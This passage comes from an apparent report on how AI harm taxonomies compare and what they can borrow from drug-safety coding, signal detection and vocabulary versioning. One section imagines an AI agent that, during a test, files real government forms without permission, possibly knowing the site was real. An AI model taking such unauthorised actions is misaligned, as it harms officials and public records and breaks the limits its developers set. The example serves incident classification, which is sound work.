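Another of Cimino's points favours separate fields. Suppose a doctor records "pneumonia" and adds "left lower lobe", and the vocabulary later gains a single term for pneumonia in that place. A search for the new term can still find the old record if the term is formally defined by the same two parts. In the same way, an AI team that stores "sexual image" and "real person" in separate fields today could find its old cases if it later adds a category for undressing apps.

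### The case for and against "other"

Cimino objects that a residual category has no meaning of its own. Its contents depend on the rest of the list, so they change whenever someone adds a category. Suppose a company receives 100 complaints a year under "other", and 40 of them are about AI companions. If it creates a category for companions, "other" will fall to 60 the next year, even though people are making the same complaints.

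The word "other" is also ambiguous, because it can mean either an unlisted harm or a lack of information. *Terminology binding with SNOMED CT to bridge differences in information structures* found this problem in two cancer report forms. One form had the option "other breast surgery" where the second had "not specified". The researchers judged that users would choose these options in the same clinical situation, but one was coded as "not recorded" and the other as any operation on the breast. MIT's causal taxonomy has a similar weakness, since "other" under "entity" covers both a different cause and an unclear one.

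A taxonomy needs an "other" category for harms that nobody foresaw. Without one, a labeller will either drop the report or force it into the nearest category. A forced label is worse than "other" because it distorts the count of a category that people trust, and it is hard to find later. Hoffmann and Frase included "other" among both their tangible and intangible harms because they expected new kinds of harm to emerge.

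MedDRA compromises by allowing "not elsewhere classified" (NEC) only in its grouping levels, which coders do not use for reports. The group "Bladder disorders NEC", for example, includes bladder stenosis and bladder granuloma, each of which has its own preferred term. The maintainers have also refused new "not otherwise specified" terms since version 6.1. These rules work for a vocabulary as large as MedDRA, with a permanent staff to consider requests for new terms. Under the same rules, a list of twelve categories would leave far more reports without a category that fits.

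For incident databases, the practical case for an "other" category is stronger, provided that each record filed there includes the taxonomy version. "Other under version 3" has a fixed meaning because version 3's list no longer changes, which answers most of Cimino's objection. The team can also use the stored text to re-sort these records and look for new harms among them.

An open-ended catch-all category doesn't work in a filter or benchmark, because nobody can write a representative set of test prompts for "all other harms" and annotators would have no rule for judging the answers. A catch-all with a limited scope can work. The one in the first Llama Guard policy, for example, covers only criminal activities.

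### How current taxonomies differ

The designs in the table differ partly because they were designed for different purposes. AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) runs a public repository of cases. *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues, 2024) presents AIAAIC's taxonomy, which was built from more than 1,500 of those cases. The framework that Hoffmann and Frase describe, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), grew out of about 100 incidents that CSET staff had annotated.

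| Design | What it divides by | Depth | Openness |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLCommons AILuminate | Mostly topic and type of crime, with some victims and kinds of damage | 12 hazard categories | Public definitions; half of the prompts are private |
| CSET framework | Kind of damage, with separate fields for the victim and for whether harm occurred | Tangible or intangible, then categories | Users can add, combine or remove categories |
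| MIT causal taxonomy | Cause, intent and timing | 3 fields, each with two values and "other" | Free to copy |
| MIT domain taxonomy | A mixture of topic, cause and damage | 7 domains, 24 subdomains | Free to copy |
| AIAAIC | Harms from documented incidents | 9 categories, 69 subcategories | An open working group of volunteers |
| HARM66+ | Harm to people or to anything else, then kind of damage; a separate list of victims | 2 domains, 11 categories, at least 66 harms | Users can add harms below fixed upper levels |

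CSET divides harm into tangible harm, which people can verify, and intangible harm, which they tend to dispute. Its annotators disagreed less about deaths and injuries than about intangible harms. In one incident, an automated camera at a Scottish football match kept following a referee's bald head instead of the ball. Some people would call that an inconvenience, while others might say the referee or the fans suffered distress. An analyst who wants a dependable trend can count only tangible harms, but this leaves out many of the harms that AI systems cause most directly, such as discrimination and loss of privacy.

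More levels do not necessarily make a taxonomy better. Toneatti and colleagues found that two coders agreed more often at MedDRA's higher, broader levels, so a team should expect its labellers to disagree more often about 66 detailed harms than about eleven categories. The detail is worth having if the team stores it and reports at the level where people agree.

Khan and Prithula say that their eleven categories are mutually exclusive. To test this, they removed each category in turn and found that some harm could then no longer be expressed. This shows that no category is redundant, but it doesn't show that they are mutually exclusive. Two categories can each contain something unique and still overlap, as the two entries for fraud do.

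An organization can publish a benchmark's category definitions and still keep its test prompts private. Vidgen and colleagues published every prompt in the early MLCommons benchmark, and warned that model developers might train on them and score well without fixing their models. MLCommons now publishes 12,000 practice prompts per language and keeps another 12,000 private for the official test. Outsiders need the definitions more than the prompts, because without the definitions they can't look for gaps in coverage.

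None of these designs deals fully with severity. Hoffmann and Frase left severity and spread for later work. Khan and Prithula treat duration and reversibility as separate attributes, which is sensible because almost any harm can be brief or lasting.

### An undressing app

An undressing app turns an ordinary photo of a clothed person into a fake nude. An EU ban on these apps, which also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material, began to apply on 2 December 2026. Suppose a pupil uses one on a photo of a 15-year-old classmate and sends the result around the school.

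Under the MLCommons list, this could be sexual content, child sexual exploitation, a sex-related crime, a privacy violation or defamation. The list has no category for harassment. The benchmark also could not test the app, because the tests MLCommons describes cover text and image inputs but only text outputs.

MIT's domain taxonomy splits the case among three subdomains. Subdomain 1.2, on toxic content, mentions child sexual abuse material and pornography. Subdomain 4.3, on fraud, scams and targeted manipulation, includes the creation of "humiliating or sexual imagery". Subdomain 2.1 covers privacy, but its title refers to leaking or "correctly inferring" sensitive information. A fake body is neither a leak nor a correct inference, so a strict labeller might not apply 2.1. The rise that MIT reports in incidents under 4.3 may also include some undressing cases, which a reader would not guess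 from the subdomain's name. The case is easy to classify in the causal taxonomy, since a human caused the harm deliberately after the app's release.

Hoffmann and Frase class deepfake pornography as an intangible harm to reputation and mental health, and as misuse by a person rather than a failure of the AI. However, the version of their framework for the AI Incident Database tracks only three kinds of intangible harm: detrimental content, unequal treatment, and violations of rights or democratic norms. Psychological harm and privacy are left for a later edition. That version has a separate field for whether a child was involved, which is better than adding a second category for every harm that can happen to children.

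HARM66+ has several plausible codes, including public shaming, "personality theft" (its own term), loss of social privacy and harm to mental health. None of its harms mentions sexual abuse. Its list of victims divides individuals only into the living and the dead, so it would not record the victim's age.

A narrow term would work better, such as "sexual image of a real person made without consent". It could belong to sexual content, privacy and harassment at once. A separate field would record whether the victim was under 18, an adult or of unknown age, and a priority rule would place cases involving children under child sexual abuse material. The incident would then count once in the total, and an analyst could still find it under any of the other categories.

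### An agent that files real forms

Most of these lists are based on the assumption that harm lies in what an AI system writes or shows. An agent can also do harm through its actions, because it can operate websites and other software. Suppose a developer tests an agent on what should be a practice copy of a government website, but the agent reaches the real site and files several forms. Even if the forms are polite and contain nothing dangerous, submitting them wastes officials' time and adds false entries to the public record.

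A filter that reads only the text would probably pass every form. The MLCommons categories don't help much either, unless the false filing counts as a nonviolent crime.

In MIT's domain taxonomy, the right subdomain depends on why the agent acted on the real site instead of the copy. If it mistook one for the other, the case belongs under lack of capability or robustness (7.3). If it knew the difference and went ahead to finish its task, the case might belong under AI that pursues goals in conflict with human ones (7.1). The developer may need weeks to find out which happened. The harm also occurred before the system's release, so an analyst who uses the causal taxonomy to filter for harms after deployment would miss it, even though it affected people outside the company.

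The CSET framework fits this case best. It requires a victim, a harm or possible harm, an AI system, and a direct link between the system's behaviour and the harm, all of which are present here. An organisation can also add its own kinds of damage, such as lost time, which Hoffmann and Frase suggest for a vehicle repair depot. If an official happened to spot the forms just before they took effect, the false entries would be a near miss, but the official's wasted time would still be a harm.

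A new category called "agents" would be a poor repair. Agents can commit fraud, leak private data or delete files, so the category would overlap with almost everything else. It makes more sense to add a field for how the harm came about, with values such as "content" and "action". The two cases could then look like this:

| Field | Undressing app | Form-filing agent |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | Sexual image of a real person | Government forms |
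| Cause | A user, deliberately | An agent during a test; reason not yet known |
| How the harm came about | Content | Action: submitted forms without permission |
| Kind of damage | Distress, loss of privacy and reputation | Staff time, false public records |
| Victim | A pupil aged 15 | A government agency and anyone named in the forms |
| Severity | Hard to reverse, as copies may remain online | Reversible if the agency can withdraw the forms |

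### Harms that a general list misses

Abercrombie and colleagues argue that most taxonomies serve professionals and governments and often overlook the wider public. People who don't recognise their experience in a taxonomy are less likely to report it. The harms can also be very local, as when a data centre strains a community's water or electricity supply. The language of the data makes the problem worse, since more than 99% of the reports in the AI Incident Database were in English when Hoffmann and Frase wrote.

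AIAAIC tried to correct this through an open call, which attracted more than 25 volunteers. They met at least every two weeks and revised definitions where their labels for the same incident differed. An open process is an improvement, but it reaches only people who know about it and have time to take part. Of the paper's 16 authors, 15 list an organisation in Europe or North America.

The usual reply is that communities can keep their own terms and map them to shared categories. MedDRA does this at its lowest level, which can include colloquial or culturally specific terms that have no unique translation in some other languages, and reports from different countries are still counted together. Hoffmann and Frase propose a similar approach for AI, in which organisations write their own versions of the framework, document every change, and map the results back to the common core. For example,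 residents near a data centre could record "no water pressure in the evening", and a national database could count it under damage to infrastructure or the environment.

This works when the shared list has a suitable category and the disagreement is only about words or detail. It doesn't work for the grief that some Reddit users felt when a company changed their AI companion, because the MIT scheme had no category for it at any level. Mapping it to "overreliance and unsafe use" would put the blame on the users, which many of them would dispute. A community should be able to reject a mapping and leave its term unattached until the editors consider a new upper category. This conflicts with Khan and Prithula's aim of keeping the upper levels stable. Stable upper levels make it easier to compare years, but if they never change, a harm that was overlooked when they were written can only be recorded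 as a subtype of another harm.

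## Grouping categories to detect a pattern

Once reports have categories, an analyst still has to decide which categories to count together. Small categories keep different problems apart, but each may hold too few reports for a rise to stand out, while a new problem can get lost among familiar ones in a large category. *A case report*, a study of drug safety vocabularies, describes the conflict between coders' need for precise terms and analysts' need to see similar conditions together.

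### Comparing one product with the rest

Large drug safety databases receive more reports than anyone could read, so regulators use statistics to choose which to read first. The usual method is disproportionality, which compares how often people report a harm for one product with how often they report it for all others.

In an invented example of the calculation, a shared database holds 100,000 complaints about AI products, and 1,000 of them concern X, an app that offers AI companions. Some people report distress after a company changed their companion's persona, meaning its personality and manner.

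| | Distress after a persona change | All other reports | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product X | a = 8 | b = 992 | 1,000 |
| Other products | c = 99 | d = 98,901 | 99,000 |

The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) is the share of X's reports that concern this harm, divided by the same share for all other products:

PRR = (a / (a + b)) / (c / (c + d)) = (8 / 1,000) / (99 / 99,000) = 8

*Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* (Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues, 2024) gives a common rule for raising an alert, which requires at least 3 reports, a ratio of at least 2 and a chi-squared value of at least 4. Chi-squared measures how far the counts are from what they would be if the product and the harm were unrelated. X has 1% of all reports, so if it were unrelated to the harm, it should have about 1% of the 107 persona reports, or 1.07.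 It has 8, which gives a chi-squared value of about 45. The rule normally includes Yates's correction, which lowers the value to about 39, so X triggers an alert with or without the correction.

The reporting odds ratio (ROR) is a similar measure, calculated as (a/b)/(c/d), and is 8.06 here. Analysts usually calculate a 95% confidence interval for it and raise an alert if the lower end is above 1. For X, the interval is 3.9 to 16.6.

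Ratios based on very few reports can be high by chance, so some regulators use Bayesian shrinkage, which pulls such ratios towards 1. *Review of Statistical Methodologies for Detecting Drug–Drug Interactions Using Spontaneous Reporting Systems* (Noguchi, Tachi and Teramachi, 2019) describes a simple version for pairs of drugs, which adds 0.5 to both the observed and the expected number of reports. With 8 reports observed and 1.07 expected, the ratio falls from 7.5 to 5.4. A product with one report and 0.13 expected also starts at about 7.5, but falls to 2.4. The FDA's more elaborate method uses the database to estimate how strong the pull should be.

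The choice of threshold matters more than the choice of statistic, according to the European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX Addendum I* (2017). In *Age-stratified safety signal mining of ADHD medications in pediatric populations*, Qin and Chen (2026) applied four methods to 2,679 combinations of a drug, an age group and an adverse event. All four methods raised an alert for 100 combinations, and at least two did so for 737. A team that requires only two methods to agree would have about seven times as many alerts to investigate as a team that requires all four.

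An alert is only a reason to read the reports. Cutroneo and colleagues warn against treating the ratio as a measure of risk, because it compares reports with other reports, not with the number of people who used the product. If X had an outage and received another 1,000 complaints about lost service, the ratio for persona changes would fall from 8 to 4, even though just as many users were distressed.

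### The same complaints at three levels

The alert for X depends on the database having a category for distress after a persona change. If the categories were finer or coarser, the same complaints would not trigger an alert.

| Grouping | Reports on X | Reports on other products | PRR | Alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distress after a persona change | 8 | 99 | 8 | Yes |
| Four narrower codes | 2 in each | About 25 in each | About 8 in each | No, too few reports |
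| General distress | 50 | 4,950 | 1 | No, ratio too low |

The four narrower codes might cover companions that became cold, lost their memories, refused affection or disappeared. X's ratio is still about 8 in each code, but none has as many as three reports.

Lowering the minimum to two reports would restore the alert but also produce more false alerts. X should have about 0.27 reports in each narrow code by chance, so a given code would have two or more about 3% of the time, and three or more about 0.3% of the time. If the database had 1,000 codes of this size, the lower minimum would produce roughly 30 false alerts for X alone, compared with about three under the usual rule.

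In the general category, distress makes up 5% of the reports both for X and for the other products. For X, this category includes the eight persona complaints and 42 other complaints. If X's total stayed at 1,000 reports and nothing else changed, its persona complaints would have to rise from 8 to 58 before its share of distress reports was twice that of the other products.

MedDRA, a terminology used in drug safety, has several preferred terms for insomnia. According to an FDA study reported by RAPS (2025), a regulatory affairs organisation, researchers who choose different terms may underestimate how common insomnia is.

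Osteonecrosis, the death of bone tissue, has the opposite problem. *Glucocorticoid-centered drug spectrum of non-jaw osteonecrosis* (Qi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) examines which drugs damage bones such as the hip. MedDRA has no preferred term for "avascular necrosis", the usual name for this damage, so most cases are recorded under "Osteonecrosis". That term also includes many cases of jaw damage, which has a different mechanism and is typical of certain osteoporosis drugs.

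The researchers went back to the individual reports and removed 9,804 of the 33,964 because they also mentioned a mouth or jaw problem or because the patient was taking the drug for an oral condition. They found alerts for 47 drugs, and 27 remained after they excluded drugs whose cases mostly concerned the jaw and alerts that reports from health professionals did not support. This filtering relied on the other fields in each report, because the category alone could not separate hip cases from jaw cases.

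### Standardised MedDRA Queries

Analysts can use different levels of the hierarchy for different purposes. A Standardised MedDRA Query (SMQ) is a saved group of preferred terms that relate to one medical condition or area of interest. The terms keep their places in the hierarchy, and analysts use the query to count them together.

An SMQ can include terms from several system organ classes. The one for angioedema, a swelling beneath the skin, includes terms from the immune, skin and eye classes (Dupuch, Dupuch et al., 2014, *Exploitation of semantic methods to cluster pharmacovigilance terms*). An SMQ can also combine symptoms, diagnoses and test results. The 2010 version of MedDRA had 84 SMQs, ranging in size from 47 terms for disorders of the white of the eye to 8,036 for cancers.

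Many SMQs have a narrow and a broad version. The narrow version contains terms that almost certainly indicate the condition, so it returns few irrelevant reports. The broad version adds terms that might indicate it, such as a symptom with several possible causes, so it misses fewer cases but gives the analyst more to read. O'Hare and colleagues recommend choosing between them according to the purpose of the search. They also describe how safety staff investigated a rare clotting disorder after some COVID-19 vaccines, using an existing SMQ for blood clots. Staff could start with it because its terms did not depend on anyone having foreseen the vaccines.

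MedDRA's own higher levels are a poor substitute for these queries. *The Development and Use of Office of New Drugs Custom Medical Queries*, which describes the FDA's own groupings, gives abdominal pain as an example. The relevant preferred terms are spread over at least two high level terms, which also contain "Breath odour" and "Hiccups". An analyst who merged the two would count many patients with no pain. The FDA office that reviews new drugs has written 104 custom groupings for clinical trials.

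Experts write these queries by hand, which is slow. *Automated Generation of Custom MedDRA Queries Using SafeTerm Medical Map* (2025) presents a system that represents a query and all the preferred terms as points in a mathematical space, then ranks the terms by how close they are to the query. The ranked list is a useful first draft, but someone still has to decide where to cut it off.

### Does grouping find harms sooner?

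The evidence is mixed, partly because researchers have measured different things.

Pearson, Hauben and colleagues searched five years of FDA reports for alerts on 26 drugs (*Influence of the MedDRA registered hierarchy on pharmacovigilance data mining results*, 2009). They counted how many alerts concerned a side effect that was missing from the drug's original label but had some support in published research. With all three statistical methods they tried, the share of such alerts was lowest for preferred terms, higher for high level terms and highest for Standardised MedDRA Queries (SMQs). This favours grouping, though a broad group may also be easier than a precise term to match with a published finding. When a group triggers an alert, users must look through its terms to find the cause.

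A large European project examined whether grouping would have sped up the detection of past safety problems. The Innovative Medicines Initiative's *Pharmacoepidemiological Research on Outcomes of Therapeutics by a European ConsorTium* (2017) reports no overall benefit from high level terms or SMQs over single preferred terms. *How to interact with medical terminologies?* mentions tests in which grouping increased the number of signals but did not necessarily lead to earlier detection. The researchers suspected that their groups contained too many terms.

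These results are compatible because grouping terms can produce more well-supported alerts and still delay the alert for a particular harm, if that harm shows up under only one term and the others dilute the signal. For routine monitoring, the European project is better evidence than Pearson and colleagues' study because it tested speed.

The European Medicines Agency recommends preferred terms for routine searches and allows other levels for specific concerns. It also suggests merging terms that are practically synonyms, meaning that a person reporting a single case could not reliably tell which one applied without a specialist's opinion. An AI team could apply the same test to the four narrow codes for X. A user whose companion no longer remembers past conversations might also call it cold, so the codes for memory loss and coldness are good candidates for merging. A companion that has disappeared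 is easy to tell apart, so that code could stay separate, although an analyst may still want to count it with the others in a saved query.

### Masking by a heavily reported product

Even a well-chosen group can miss a pattern if another product has a great many reports of the same harm. Those reports raise the baseline for every other product, an effect called masking.

In the example, let Y be another companion app with 9,000 of the 99,000 reports on other products. Y retires its most popular persona, and 810 of its reports now concern distress about the change. The remaining 90,000 reports include 90 such complaints. X still has 8 in 1,000, but its ratio is now:

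(8 / 1,000) / (900 / 99,000) = 0.88

The alert for X disappears, although nothing about X has changed. Without Y's reports, the ratio is 8 again. Dividing 8 by the ratio with Y's reports included gives a masking ratio of about 9.

COVID-19 vaccination provided a large natural test of masking. In 2021, reports that concerned only these vaccines made up 49% of the new reports in VigiBase, the World Health Organization's database. Montes-Grajales, Garcia-Serna and Mestres (2023), in *Impact of the COVID-19 pandemic on the spontaneous reporting and signal detection*, calculated alerts with and without these reports in VigiBase and two national databases. Excluding them raised the number of drugs with an alert for headache from 221 to 387, and for myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, from 190 to 280. Both events were among the 35, out of 919 studied, whose share of reports had grown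 most, so these results are weak evidence about masking in general.

*Assessing the Extent and Impact of the Masking Effect of Disproportionality Analyses* (Maignen, Hauben and colleagues, 2014) examined almost 50,000 drug-event combinations. Some masking affected about 60% of combinations in the European database and 84% in the drug company Pfizer's, but important masking affected only 0.003%, mostly among rarely reported events. Removing the product responsible for the most masking still revealed 974 new alerts in the European database, some for real side effects. Most of these had presumably been just below the threshold, where a small change in the baseline is enough to trigger an alert.

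The heavily reported product can also create alerts. When its reports are mostly about other harms, they enlarge the comparison group without adding cases of the harm being checked, which lowers the baseline. In *An exploratory study of the impact of COVID-19 vaccine spontaneous reporting*, Micallef, Dogné and colleagues (2023) rechecked 52 signals from the European database without the vaccine reports. One alert disappeared, and the vaccine reports had made the statistical evidence look stronger for 35 of the 52 signals. They had also masked five signals, including heavy menstrual bleeding with caplacizumab, a drug for a clotting disorder, for which the lower end of the confidence interval rose from 0.98 to 3.47 once they were removed.

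It therefore makes sense to calculate the ratios both ways and look at the alerts that change. Comparing similar reports with each other also helps. For children, *Masking by vaccines in pediatric drug safety signal detection* (Ferrajolo, 2018) recommends separate analyses by age and leaving out vaccines when the suspected reaction is often reported after vaccination.

Masking may matter more for AI than for medicines, because rarely reported events are the most vulnerable to it and most AI harms have few reports in any database. The effect can also be strong for a single harm. Qi and colleagues calculated ratios for 34 drugs with no plausible link to osteonecrosis. The ratios should have been close to 1, but the median was 0.16 because a few other drugs accounted for so many of the cases. Removing the reports on those drugs raised the other estimates about 2.35-fold. If one chatbot dominated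 an AI database in this way, a harm could make up several times its normal share of a smaller competitor's reports without reaching an alert threshold.

### Saved queries for AI logs

An AI company could save queries that search its incident records and its moderation logs, which list what its filters and reviewers flagged. For the persona problem, the narrow version might collect reports under the four specific codes. The broad version could add reports under general distress or dependence on AI, but only those that mention an update or a change in the companion. Without this condition, the broad version would include all the general distress reports, and the ratio would fall back towards 1.

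Queries can also use fields other than the harm category. To monitor agents that act without permission, an analyst could select every record in which an action caused the harm, whether the topic is fraud, privacy or deleted files. Each incident should count once, even if several of its codes match the query.

One user can trigger hundreds of flags in a moderation log in an afternoon, so it is better to count users or conversations than flags. A new filter rule can also cause a sudden rise in flags when users' behaviour hasn't changed. But a company knows how many conversations took place, so it can calculate a rate per million directly, which drug regulators usually can't do from spontaneous reports.

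The team should write down each query and its alert rule before looking at a product's numbers. Someone who tries enough groupings will eventually find one that produces an alert, or one that makes an embarrassing alert go away.

The European Medicines Agency advises organisations to test a detection system on their own database, since performance varies between databases. An AI company could take 20 harms it has already confirmed and run its old reports through the system month by month. It would record how many of the 20 triggered an alert, how early each alert came, and what share of all alerts turned out to be real. Running the test once with single categories and once with saved queries would show which works better on that company's data.

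### Averages that hide a failing category

An average safety score is an extreme form of merging. It puts every harm in one group, so small improvements in some categories can hide a serious failure in another.

A benchmark might have 1,000 prompts in each of 12 categories. If the old version of a chatbot gives 20 bad answers in every category, it fails on 240 prompts, or 2%. If the new version gives 120 bad answers in self-harm and 10 in each of the other 11 categories, it fails on 230 prompts, or 1.9%. The overall failure rate improves slightly even though failures on self-harm increase sixfold.

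Publishing scores by category solves this when each category has enough prompts. With very few, the scores become as unreliable as the ratios for rare drug reactions. For example, the first Llama Guard had roughly 22 self-harm prompts left for testing, so one changed answer would move the score by about 4.5 percentage points. A developer can publish the average alongside the worst category's score and its number of prompts.

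### When reports lack a product or a comparison group

A reasonable objection is that these methods need data that AI reports often lack. A news story may mention "a chatbot" without naming it, and a report that doesn't identify the product can't go in either row of the table. Users rarely know which model version they were talking to, so nobody can tell whether a rise followed an update.

The databases' small size is another obstacle. The MIT tracker covers 1,600 incidents, so a product with 1% of them has 16, which is only one or two per category with even a dozen categories. Public incident databases are therefore better for reading individual cases and spotting broad trends than for comparing products. The ratios are more practical to use with a large company's complaint log, or with a national system that collects complaints from many companies.

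For those, a few fields would meet most of the objection:

| Field | What it allows |
|---|---|
| Product and developer | Comparing one product with the others |
| Model version and date of the event | Comparing reports before and after an update |
| Type of use, such as companionship or coding | Choosing products with similar users |
| Source, such as a user, a journalist or an automatic flag | Checking whether an alert depends on one kind of reporter |
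| Case number | Removing duplicate reports of the same event |

The type of use matters because complaints about persona changes will be rare for coding assistants, and any companion app would look alarming beside them. X's ratio therefore means more if the other products are companion apps too. But a narrow comparison group can hide a signal if one product dominates it. In Qin and Chen's data, a single drug, methylphenidate, accounted for 51% of the reports, and no adverse event for it triggered all four methods. Qin and Chen then compared it with all drug reports for children and got the same result, which makes it less likely that the narrow group had hidden a signal.

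A company with only one product can compare versions of that product. If persona complaints make up 0.8% of reports on the new version and 0.1% on the old one, the ratio is 8, the same as for X. The company can get the version from its logs, so the user doesn't need to know it. An outside database could record the date and look up which version was current, although this is less reliable when a company releases an update to some users before others. Publicity about an update can bring in more complaints. The European Medicines Agency notes that ratios are less sensitive to general publicity than raw counts, because publicity tends to increase other reports on the product too.

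Some reports will never have these fields, and some harms are too serious for reviewers to wait for three cases. Drug safety has a list of "designated medical events", which are rare, serious conditions that are often caused by a medicine when they do occur, such as a dangerous heart rhythm called torsade de pointes. An AI company could keep a similar list, with items such as a chatbot encouraging a suicide attempt, and have someone read every matching report, whatever the ratio.

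## Adding, splitting and retiring categories

A saved query works only while its categories keep the same meaning. But new harms need new categories, and every revision affects records already coded. MedDRA's maintainers have dealt with this conflict since 1999. AI taxonomies are also changing quickly, usually with less help for people using the old data.

### How MedDRA changes

MedDRA belongs to the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), where drug regulators and the pharmaceutical industry agree on common standards. ICH chose the Maintenance and Support Services Organization (MSSO) by open tender to maintain the vocabulary, and an ICH committee oversees its work. Companies pay a subscription fee based on their turnover. Regulators, academics and healthcare providers pay nothing, according to O'Hare and colleagues.

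MedDRA users request new terms, changes to existing ones or better translations through an online tool. The MSSO's medical officers, including an international panel, check that each request is medically accurate and fits MedDRA's rules. Approved changes come out in English on 1 March or 1 September, and in 23 other languages two weeks later. Between releases, the MSSO publishes weekly files of the changes it has approved so far to help users prepare.

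The reviewers reject a fair number of requests. ICH's *What's New MedDRA Version 25.1* (2022) lists 1,083 requests, of which the reviewers approved 871, rejected 210 and postponed two. RegIntelHub reported that they approved 1,042 of 1,380 requests for version 29.0, in March 2026. The MSSO publishes an explanation of every decision, including rejections, so users can check whether someone has already requested the same term.

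Some MedDRA releases cause more work than others. Version 25.1 changed only the two lowest levels of the hierarchy. Version 29.0 also added one high level term, merged another, and made 255 changes to preferred terms that affected existing Standardised MedDRA Queries. Analysts who use those queries needed to check whether their results had changed.

MedDRA's maintainers mark a lowest level term as "non-current" rather than deleting it when it becomes outdated or turns out to be vague, ambiguous or misspelled, as MedDRA MSSO explains. Software can then stop coders from choosing the term for new reports, while analysts can still find the old reports that contain it. In version 25.1, about 11% of lowest level terms (9,304 of 85,668) were non-current.

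### The extra release for COVID-19

MedDRA 23.0 came out on 1 March 2020 with no term for COVID-19, and the next release was due in September. Until then, coders would have had to use broader terms, which would have mixed COVID-19 cases with other infections. In *Pandemic preparedness in vaccine safety and regulation*, Younus and van Hunsel (2026) call the six-month cycle incompatible with the emergency.

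The MSSO therefore issued an extra release on 19 April, seven weeks after the regular one. It completed a process that normally takes six months in a few days, and explained the changes in two webinars for more than 1,100 participants. Later releases added terms as doctors learned more about the disease.

| Release | What it added |
|---|---|
| 23.0, 1 March 2020 | Nothing on COVID-19 |
| Extra release, 19 April 2020 | 68 terms for infection, tests, exposure and treatment |
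| 23.1, September 2020 | More than 60 further terms and a saved query for COVID-19 |
| 24.0, March 2021 | Terms for vaccine reactions and long COVID |
| 25.1, September 2022 | 11 more terms, including "COVID-19 rebound" |

Nobody could have written the whole list in April 2020, because long COVID was not yet a recognised condition. The maintainers prepared the vaccine terms in advance, but the terms still arrived about three months after vaccination began in December 2020. "COVID-19 rebound" is a useful model for small additions. It is a lowest level term under the preferred term "COVID-19", so coders can record the detail without changing the number of COVID-19 cases.

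Some users may be slow to adopt a term after it is published. O'Hare and colleagues say that national authorities and users in some regions adopted the new terms late because regulatory timetables, local approval procedures and levels of readiness differed. They give no figures for the delays. Younus and van Hunsel, who work at the Iraqi and Dutch drug safety centres, make the same point, but they are summarising that paper and add no independent evidence.

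These delays matter because a recipient who still has the old version cannot look up a term that exists only in the new one. The Danish Medicines Agency's *Guidance on MedDRA version upgrade* (2007, updated March 2026) tells organisations that exchange reports to coordinate the date they switch.

When a term is added late, earlier reports also have to be recoded, and this backlog can grow quickly in an emergency. The Dutch centre processed more than 233,000 reports on COVID-19 vaccines, about eight times its normal annual intake, and could not keep up by hand. The MSSO has since written procedures for future emergency releases. An AI incident database could write similar procedures before an emergency, setting out who may approve an urgent category and how to notify users.

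### What a revision does to old records

The effect depends on the type of change. Software can handle some changes by itself, but others require someone to reread the original reports.

| Change | Can software convert old records? | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Rename a category | Yes | Editors may change the meaning along with the name |
| Merge two categories | Yes | The distinction is lost unless the team keeps the old codes |
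| Move a category to another group | Yes | The totals of both groups change |
| Split a category | No | The new categories start at zero |
| Add a category for a harm that was scattered across several others | No | An old harm looks new |
| Retire a category | Only if one other category replaces it | A search for the replacement misses the old cases |

*Real-World Use of Controlled Terminologies, Ontologies, and Vocabularies for Evidence Generation* (Ostropolets, Korsik and colleagues, 2026) describes how such changes affect medical research. It examines OHDSI, a network that converts health records from 54 countries to a common format so that researchers can run the same study in many places. In a 2023 survey with 183 responses, users reported two problems with new versions of the network's shared vocabulary.

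First, when a new version rearranged the hierarchy, searches for a disease and everything below it produced a different set of codes. Researchers often search this way, and the different codes could select different patients. Second, some codes moved from one database table to another, so a search of the original table no longer found them.

The survey does not show how often these problems changed a study's results. Respondents were volunteers, and 87% were confident in the vocabulary's integrity. But both problems follow from how the searches work, so an AI database would have them too. If its editors moved "cloned voice" from fraud to privacy, a search for all privacy incidents would find more the next day, even if no new incidents had happened.

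At the time of the survey, users could download only the current version of the vocabulary. OHDSI has offered older versions since August 2024, along with a way to compare any two. It also announces changes in advance and explains in plain language how they may affect research. According to *OHDSI Standardized Vocabularies*, when a source drops a concept, the network keeps it and gives it an end date, much as MedDRA keeps its non-current terms.

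Researchers differ on whether to convert old codes to a single version of MedDRA. Qin and Chen analysed eleven years of FDA reports without converting them, because they had no MedDRA subscription. In *An Updated Comprehensive Pharmacovigilance Study of Drug-Induced Breast Cancer*, the researchers first updated all the terms to version 27.0. Converting is better for studying long-term trends, since a term added halfway through would otherwise seem to start from zero. But it can't recover details that the original coder left out.

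*Medical Coding Dictionary Management & Maintenance* (2024) recommends that organisations keep every version they have used, name the version in each report and make sure they can recode old data. It also recommends checking how a new version would affect existing codes before switching.

If software can't convert the records, a team can estimate the effect of a revision by coding one sample under both versions. Health statisticians do this when a country adopts a new edition of the International Classification of Diseases. The result is a comparability ratio:

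comparability ratio = cases under the new version / cases under the old version

Suppose a company narrows its definition of self-harm. In a random sample of old incidents, 60 met the old definition and 45 of those, or 75%, meet the new one. The company recorded 200 self-harm incidents in the last year of the old version and 160 in the first year of the new one. The new definition alone would have reduced 200 incidents to about 150, so it could account for the entire 20% fall.

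The 160 self-harm incidents the company recorded also aren't enough to conclude that such incidents have risen. With only 60 cases in the sample, the true ratio could reasonably be anywhere from 0.64 to 0.86, so the company should expect between 128 and 172 incidents if nothing has changed.

### How AI taxonomies have changed

Four revisions show how differently AI organisations handle these problems.

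| Taxonomy | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| MLCommons benchmark | 13 categories, with tests for 7 (April 2024) | 12 categories, all with tests (December 2024) |
| Llama Guard | 6 categories (December 2023) | 11 categories (April 2024), then 14 (July 2024) |
| MIT domain taxonomy | 23 subdomains (December 2024) | 24 subdomains (by June 2026) |
| MIT incident tracker | 10 types of harm | 13 types of harm (2026) |

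MLCommons dropped its separate category for elections and now treats electoral advice as a form of specialised advice. It also changed the prompts and the grading, so scores from the two versions of its benchmark aren't comparable. This probably mattered little, because MLCommons had warned users not to assess real systems with the early version.

For Llama Guard 2, Meta replaced its own six categories with the MLCommons list, which other developers could also use. The model covered 11 of the list's 13 categories. Meta left out elections and defamation because a filter needs current facts to judge them. Llama Guard 3 added both, and a category for abuse of code interpreters, the tools that let a chatbot run programs.

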